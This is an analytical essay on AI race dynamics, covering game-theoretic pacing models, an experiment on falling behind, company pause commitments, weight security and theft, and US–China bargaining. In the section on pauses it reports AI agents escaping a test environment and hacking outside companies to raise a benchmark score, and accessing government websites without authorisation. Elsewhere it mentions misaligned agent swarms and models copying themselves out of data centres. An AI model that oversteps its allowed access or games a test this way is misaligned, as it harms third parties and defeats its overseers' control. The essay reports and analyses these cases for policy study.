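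Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's new systems become visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can therefore race for the length of the delay before its rival notices. If the delay is six months and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm gains the equivalent of three months at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot catch up because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

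Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives any delay when the hazard is high, survives only a short enough delay when it is intermediate, and does not survive any delay when it is low. They suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Their result differs from the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous, because the firms in their model can use that knowledge to reward restraint. In a race where everyone chooses once, nobody can respond to a rival's restraint or punish its cheating.

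The model leaves out the main use of a lead in plans for a safe transition, which is to pause and move staff and compute to alignment research. Its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader that pauses cannot speed up that research. The model also has no finish line after which the winner takes everything. Such a prize could make the leader much less willing to let its rival catch up.

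### Followers that gamble and followers that give up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm can cause a disaster, so a follower adds no danger by racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies a race in which the follower can also cause one. Two states are learning about a dangerous technology, and each has reached one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

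Suppose the leader is at level two and the follower at level one. The follower can deploy only a version it barely understands, but at level two it could deploy something equally powerful with much less risk. Whether it waits depends on its enmity and on how likely its present technology is to work. If either is low enough, it waits, and the race is safer with a gap than with a tie. If both are high, it deploys without waiting, and the race becomes safer when it catches up. If the product of the two is very low, neither state deploys anything until one has mastered the technology, and there is no danger.

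Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can win only by taking a shortcut. Other countries might therefore make a race safer by helping the follower catch up or helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower stops trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally and think it may be better to reduce enmity between the states. In their model, greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

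In the model, safety research can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the follower holds back if deploying its most powerful version has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, the leader waits too. Research that reduces the risk from just above 17% to just below it makes both states deploy their most powerful versions, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements reduce the danger again. A leader that shares partial results from its alignment work could therefore tempt a cautious follower to deploy.

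In this model, chance alone determines how fast states learn, so a leader cannot extend its lead by spending more. A state's chance of succeeding also doesn't depend directly on how far ahead it is. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues examine the safest one, and real states may behave less safely.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, with each person representing a company, and could see each other's progress and previous choice. In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

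Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

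The researchers had planned to compare the groups with maximums of 60% and 90%, and found no difference between them. From the second round onwards, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players in the group with a maximum of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved, chose it 64% of the time. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

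The opponent's previous choice had the clearest influence on what players did. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last choice, position and group. This is strong evidence that players respond to each other, although the researchers looked for it only after their planned comparisons had failed.

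The evidence about position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of advantage lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, each step of advantage was instead estimated to raise the odds by 18% or more. Players who got ahead often did so by choosing Unsafe, so the analysis cannot easily separate the effect of being ahead from a player's existing habit of choosing Unsafe.

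*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with advanced language models and extended it to more than two companies. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people varied more. An AI system that advises a company or government on a race may therefore predict a human rival's response poorly.

### Whether a distant follower takes more risks

Extending the lead can make a race safer if followers give up when they are far behind, but it could make the race more dangerous if they take more risks instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states that know they are far behind usually compete less. They cite Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to race. North Korea did build them, and they attribute this to its greater enmity. But these countries also differed in their alliances and in the threats they faced, so the cases don't isolate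 the effect of being far behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han found some sign that followers take more risks, but the rules of their game encouraged this. The loser earned little. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 units, compared with a prize of 100. A disaster also harmed only the winner who caused it, so a follower could gamble without worrying that a disaster would hurt it even if it lost. Stafford and colleagues instead assume that a disaster harms both sides.

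The experiment also provides little evidence about very distant followers. Over the expected race length of nine rounds, a player could fall at most 4.5 steps behind, and only if the two players made opposite choices in every round. The statistical analysis estimated a single effect per step, so it would not have detected a pattern in which players gambled when slightly behind and gave up when far behind. Stafford and colleagues predict this pattern when enmity is high, so the experiment does not contradict their model.

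An experiment could test this pattern by starting some players much further behind and making both players lose their earnings if a disaster occurs. But it would not show how a government would behave. A government some months behind in AI might wait or gamble, depending on how much its leaders mind losing and whether they think their current systems could win.

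## Company promises to pause that depend on what rivals do

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is only as careful as its margin over the next team allows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (current version 8 July 2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a similar condition. Under the policy, if Anthropic is well ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will hold back its most powerful AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

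### When Anthropic has promised to delay

The promise concerns what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

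An appendix to the policy sets out three promises, each of which depends on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
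| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of this kind | To match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

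The first two promises don't cover a careless rival close behind. If a Chinese lab with weak safeguards were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic would have no commitment to delay, no matter how careful OpenAI and Google were.

The first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, so missing information also releases Anthropic from it. This evidence will often be hard to get because companies keep some of their best models private. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often know too little to tell which situation it is in and will then have to use its judgement.

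Even when the first promise applies, it gives the company less time than its full lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead, considers any lead shorter than three months insignificant, and needs nine months to make its safety case. If it stops and its rival doesn't, the promise lapses after three months, with a third of the safety work done. A one-year lead would give it enough time to finish. Anthropic does not say how long a lead must be to count as significant.

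Anthropic can still pause when none of the promises applies, and says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' systems pose similar dangers anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse, but they don't oblige it to stop.

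The first promise may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, whether its promise requires a delay depends on whether a competitor will soon have one too.

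### How the promise became conditional

Under earlier versions of the policy, a pause depended only on the danger. The first version, from 2023, set a series of safety levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original explanation that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

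Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and the new version included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current text, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

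This argument applies best to a pause long enough for a company to lose its place at the frontier. It is less convincing for a delay of a few weeks by a company that is months ahead, which would still be ahead when it resumed. In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when none of the promises in the appendix required it to, and described that revision as mostly a clarification.

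The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the February rewrite broke Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. One argument for the change is that a company has less reason to break a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic is keeping the new promise, because the promise depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models.

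OpenAI sets safety requirements for its own models but reserves the right to relax them. In an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

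A long lead protects OpenAI's safeguards less than it protects Anthropic's first promise. OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, even if the rival is far behind. A company a year behind could give OpenAI grounds to do so as soon as that company's systems became dangerous enough to count as high-risk.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that early in 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action by regulators.

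### Calls for a slowdown that includes everyone

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that if a single lab stopped, this would only change who was in front, and warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Each lab would also need to be able to check that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

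Anthropic promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, doubted that this research would solve the main problem, which is getting rival states to commit. It added that an effective pause would involve worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, described the same difficulty, saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for mechanisms that might be useful later, not for an immediate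 slowdown.

Several of the signers have real influence over how fast their companies move, including Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Willison reports that the number of signatures grew from 1,171 to 1,324. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

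In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

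Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but does not slow the company down. Amodei thought coordinated pacing could provide time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

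By the end of November, Anthropic had agreed to slow itself somewhat by delaying its next model and adopting a 14-day trial version of the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants for the whole industry. It still wants most of the restraint to come from a rule that applies to all companies.

### Pauses while rivals were close

Fear of being overtaken does not always stop a company from pausing. OpenAI paused its model training in 2026 even though its rivals were close behind and did not pause theirs. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause, according to Axios. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that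 the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set no condition about what rivals did. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but did not meet OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

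On 30 November, without an incident to prompt it, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the delay, because people who would have improved the next model will now be doing other work.

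In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that the companies were close competitors when all of this happened, and that both acknowledged slowing down would have drawbacks for them. Each pause at OpenAI followed evidence that its own systems had got out of control, and there is no sign that either company's lead had suddenly grown. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that fear of the technology can outweigh fear of losing, at least for a while. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a company can benefit from slowing down even if its rival never slows down, provided the danger is high enough.

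Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead. Lifland estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks sets progress back by only a few days. A company may also stop after a security breach for ordinary business reasons, since another break-in could lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. And OpenAI had already paused more than once by the time Anthropic announced its delay, so Anthropic had less reason to fear slowing down alone.

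Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, which had caused it to pause. Gao's claim can be consistent with that pause if a company is willing to stop long enough to fix a fault but not long enough to let others overtake it.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. This would reduce a company's revenue but not necessarily its lead, because the company could still use the models to speed up its research. Anthropic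 responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Critics who see self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He argued that Amodei should not be trusted with so much power over the industry's speed. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep them in the same order, which benefits the leader. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already doubted the June proposal. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

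Self-interest explains Anthropic's position better than it explains its competitors' support. Karpf himself reports that Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and he describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI. A company that is behind has less to gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking, though it might still welcome relief from racing.

In his November essay, Amodei gives a different reason for wanting to be ahead. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier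 Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't.

The November delay does little to settle this argument. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect a serious loss. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he attached no condition about rivals. But he also called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

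Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At about the same time, it will have to decide whether to extend its delay. If it kept waiting while a rival overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that a company can put safety ahead of its lead than a six-week postponement is.

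## Security spending and the loss of a lead through theft and copying

When Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026, it planned to use part of the delay to improve security. A company with a rival a few weeks behind would find such a delay harder to accept. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that only the highest level of security would assure safety, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because the company would be under time pressure from less careful companies.

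Security in turn protects the lead. How far a rival catches up by copying the leader's work depends on what it copies and on the chips and skills it already has.

### Stolen weights, leaked ideas and departing staff

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief who takes a model's weights can run the model at once and train it further without doing any research. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) notes that the thief can also remove the model's safety training. But the thief still doesn't know how to build the next model, and a thief with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies. The theft wipes out the lead for the moment, but the leader may pull ahead again.

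Stolen research ideas help with every later model, but the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly tripled each year what developers could do with the same compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods a year out of date can therefore train as if it had about a thirtieth of the leader's compute. Stealing the leader's methods would raise that only to a tenth.

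Ideas are much harder to guard than model weights because they can be stored in far less data. In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumed that a thief would need to copy about 2 terabytes to steal a model's weights, but only about a kilobyte to steal a damaging share of a month's best ideas. If a data centre could send out no more than 0.4 megabytes a second, stealing the weights would take almost two months. A kilobyte would take a fraction of a second to send, and an employee could also memorise it.

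Dean estimated that around 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its research ideas. Based on the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project, Dean assumed that about 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking secrets to the other side. Staff can also take ideas with them when they change jobs. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could get ideas out of former employees. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. A company that hires a rival's researcher gains know-how that may never have been written down, but not the rival's chips, and the know-how goes out of date.

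Companies also give ideas away by publishing them. In 2017, researchers described a way to train models on people's judgements of their answers, which later made chatbots far more useful. A rival that had obtained the method before publication could have improved every language model it trained, and after publication any company could do the same. Keeping an idea secret protects it only until someone else comes up with it, which may take weeks or years.

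### How much distillation explains

Distillation requires only the answers that the leader's model gives its users, so a follower can do it without a break-in. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic called it "an industrial-scale, covert campaign".

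Distillation gives the follower a model with similar abilities at a fraction of the cost, but not the leader's weights or the methods used to produce them. Anthropic says the follower still needs a minimum amount of compute. The follower can also copy only the models it can access, so a company that keeps its best model to itself protects that part of its lead from distillation, though not from theft.

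Anthropic argues that distillation keeps Chinese labs close, citing a former ByteDance researcher who said the labs use it as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months the shortcut saves them. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the labs' dependence on distillation an unfounded assumption. His objections are mostly about other matters, such as the harm that broad rules against distillation could do to American developers, so they don't settle how much the labs depend on it.

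DeepSeek's success shows that Chinese labs also make advances of their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that two of its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better methods. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, so the low figure is not evidence of copying. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

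The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The difference implies that continuing American progress saves China four to eight months in total. Distillation would account for only part of that, so four to eight months is a rough upper limit on its contribution.

### Security levels and where companies stand

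Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
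| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even level 5 is no guarantee. RAND's definition requires only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most such operations.

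In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, puts them broadly at level 3, with a few measures closer to level 4. It also says that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about its Mythos Preview model and exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay doesn't report that anyone stole the weights, but these lapses did not require the resources of a state.

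Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) aims for strong protection against "most attackers", which leaves out the strongest ones. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's safety policy recommends level 4 security for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. If every company had to meet that standard, none would lose ground to the others by doing so.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what security level 5 would require. Companies would develop and train their models on a network with no outside connections. They would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and let only tested and approved code run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop the weights from leaving even if other defences failed. Companies would vet staff extensively, and nobody could work alone in the most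 sensitive areas. Some of this may need government help, and today's AI chips lack some of the necessary protections.

The group behind the standard wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late, since Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On the present path, automated AI research is also likely to arrive before level 5 does, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

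### What strong security costs in time

Estimates of how long it takes to build strong security vary widely. Dean forecast that going from security level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even if the government made it a top priority. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggested that level 5 could take five years of research and development. A company loses some of its lead when it moves engineers from research to security, and when the new security rules slow research down. It loses less than a month of its lead for each month of construction, because its researchers can keep working.

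That slowdown could be large. Thiergart said in 2025 that restricting access to information as strictly as secret government programmes do, by dividing it up among staff, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but level 5 protection for ideas would keep people working on the most sensitive ones from seeing the others. It would also ban remote work on protected ideas and restrict travel. Level 5 protection for weights might make it impossible to spread a training run over several sites, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on physical storage devices.

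Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts largely agreed on the need for strong security and its high cost, but disagreed on whether it was worth it. They give no figure for how much security slows work. Anthropic has tried to measure this with a project that its *Previous goals* (2026) describes as a small-scale test of its work under extreme security. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase to work on broader security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test the loss of productivity, but hadn't published a figure. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

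Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. Government funding would reduce the cost to companies, but American researchers could still lose time relative to Chinese ones.

### A nine-month lead with and without a security slowdown

Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and gives up two months of progress to install strong security, which reduces its lead to seven months. If a thief takes the weights, the leader loses its remaining lead. Suppose also that the security cuts the chance of theft by four fifths, from p to 0.2p. The expected lead is then 9(1 − p) months without the security and 7(1 − 0.2p) months with it.

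| Chance of theft without the slowdown | Chance of theft with it | Expected lead without the slowdown | Expected lead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 20% | 4% | 7.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 30% | 6% | 6.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 10% | 4.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 80% | 16% | 1.8 months | 5.9 months |

The two-month slowdown increases the expected lead if the chance of theft is above about 26%. That threshold is about 71% for a leader only three months ahead and about 14% for one 18 months ahead. A leader with a short lead may therefore rationally leave its weights poorly guarded, even though a theft could eliminate that lead.

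Nobody knows the real chance of theft, but it may well be above 26%. Dean reports that polls at AI security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most, and a leader may need its lead for only part of the period before 2030.

Comparing expected leads can also be misleading, because a plan with a shorter expected lead may be more likely to leave enough time for safety work. If the chance of theft is 20% without extra security and the leader needs six months for safety work, it has an 80% chance of keeping enough time. Extra security raises that chance to 96%, even though the resulting slowdown reduces the expected lead. If the work needs eight months, the slowdown leaves too little time even if nothing is stolen.

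A theft may also do less damage than the example assumes. If the thief needed three months to put the stolen model to use, the slowdown would be worthwhile only above about 38%. Guarding the weights also does little to stop distillation or to keep departing staff from taking ideas with them.

### When secrecy adds to the danger

Marsh is unsure whether the United States should build data centres that meet security level 5. Such centres would greatly reduce the risk of weight theft, but they would also hide AI progress from outsiders and make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. "Bad security is kind of like transparency," Marsh writes. A company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to develop more advanced ones, so better security could speed up the race.

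Theft is a poor form of transparency, however, because the public and independent safety researchers learn nothing from it, while the spy's government may use what it learns to catch up. Publishing all research, as some people propose, would inform everyone but give up much of the lead.

Secrecy can also hide dangerous practices from a company's own staff, because fewer people can recognise and report a dangerous project when each researcher sees only a small part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their security measures from level 2 onwards, but at level 4 they add reviews of what staff publish and post on social media.

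Strong security can also help contain AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues say many defences against hostile states would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of a data centre. A company would benefit from that even if it had no rivals.

Agreements between countries pose a harder problem. Unless the danger is very high, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a slower pace only if they notice soon enough when a rival speeds up. This is harder to notice when the rival's data centre is isolated. A company could admit vetted evaluators without opening its network to the outside, but the United States would be far more reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into a building designed to keep out Chinese spies.

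## Whether a larger lead gives more bargaining power

The American and Chinese governments would have to strike a deal before either could inspect the other's data centres. In its 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that the prospects for working with China on AI safety are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also considers a lead essential for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. But in a standard model of bargaining, a lead can get the leader better terms without making an agreement more likely.

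### The range of possible deals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off dividing whatever they are fighting over. His model also applies to a race. Suppose everything the two countries are competing for has a total value of 1. If they race, the leader wins all of it with probability p, and each side faces downsides such as the money spent, the risk of war and the danger that somebody loses control of an AI system.

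Suppose p is 0.6 and racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.15. The leader can expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from racing, so it accepts any deal worth at least 0.45. The rival can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so it will give the leader up to 0.75. Both sides prefer any deal that gives the leader between 0.45 and 0.75 to a race.

If the lead grows until p is 0.8, the leader accepts no less than a 0.65 share and the rival concedes up to 0.95. If they meet in the middle, the leader's share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But the range of possible deals stays the same width, because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of racing.

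| Situation | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's cost of racing | Rival's cost of racing | Range of possible deals (leader's share) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Longer lead | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Longer lead that also makes racing safer for the leader | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Short lead, but a more dangerous race | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.50 |

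A longer lead may also reduce the leader's cost of racing, since it can spend more months on safety before a rival overtakes it. If that cost falls to 0.05, the leader rejects anything below 0.75 and the range of acceptable deals narrows by a third. If the race instead becomes more dangerous for both countries, the range widens. In this model, a lead gets the leader better terms, but the danger to both sides makes a deal possible.

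A narrower range of deals that both sides would accept matters less if the race really has become safer, because failing to agree then does less harm. It matters more if the leader wrongly believes this, because it would then turn down deals that would have made it better off.

Better terms for the leader are not necessarily safer. A government that is far ahead could get everyone to accept inspections and a limit on how fast they develop AI, or it could insist that only its rival slow down. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on what the leader wants from the negotiation as well as how strong its position is.

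### What it costs to check a deal

So far some deal is always better than racing. One reason rivals may still fail to agree is that they disagree about who would win. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and the rival puts the leader's chance at 0.45, the leader demands at least 0.65 and the rival offers no more than 0.60.

The deal itself also has costs, since inspectors may learn secrets and each country has to watch for cheating. Suppose this costs each side 0.12. With a p of 0.8 and racing costs of 0.15 each, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. If racing costs the leader only 0.05, no deal is possible, because the leader needs at least 0.87 and the rival concedes no more than 0.83. Less costly checks can make a deal possible again. If the deal costs each side 0.05, both would accept anything that gives the leader between 0.80 and 0.90.

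Marsh reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks even a small investment in ways to verify an agreement would widen the bargaining range. He also thinks whether a larger lead would help depends on how much each side already wants a deal. If Beijing is stalling, a stronger American position might persuade it to negotiate. If both sides are close to wanting a deal, making the race less risky for the United States could leave no terms that both would accept. If China expects to lose, it already has a strong incentive to seek a deal, so more pressure may achieve little.

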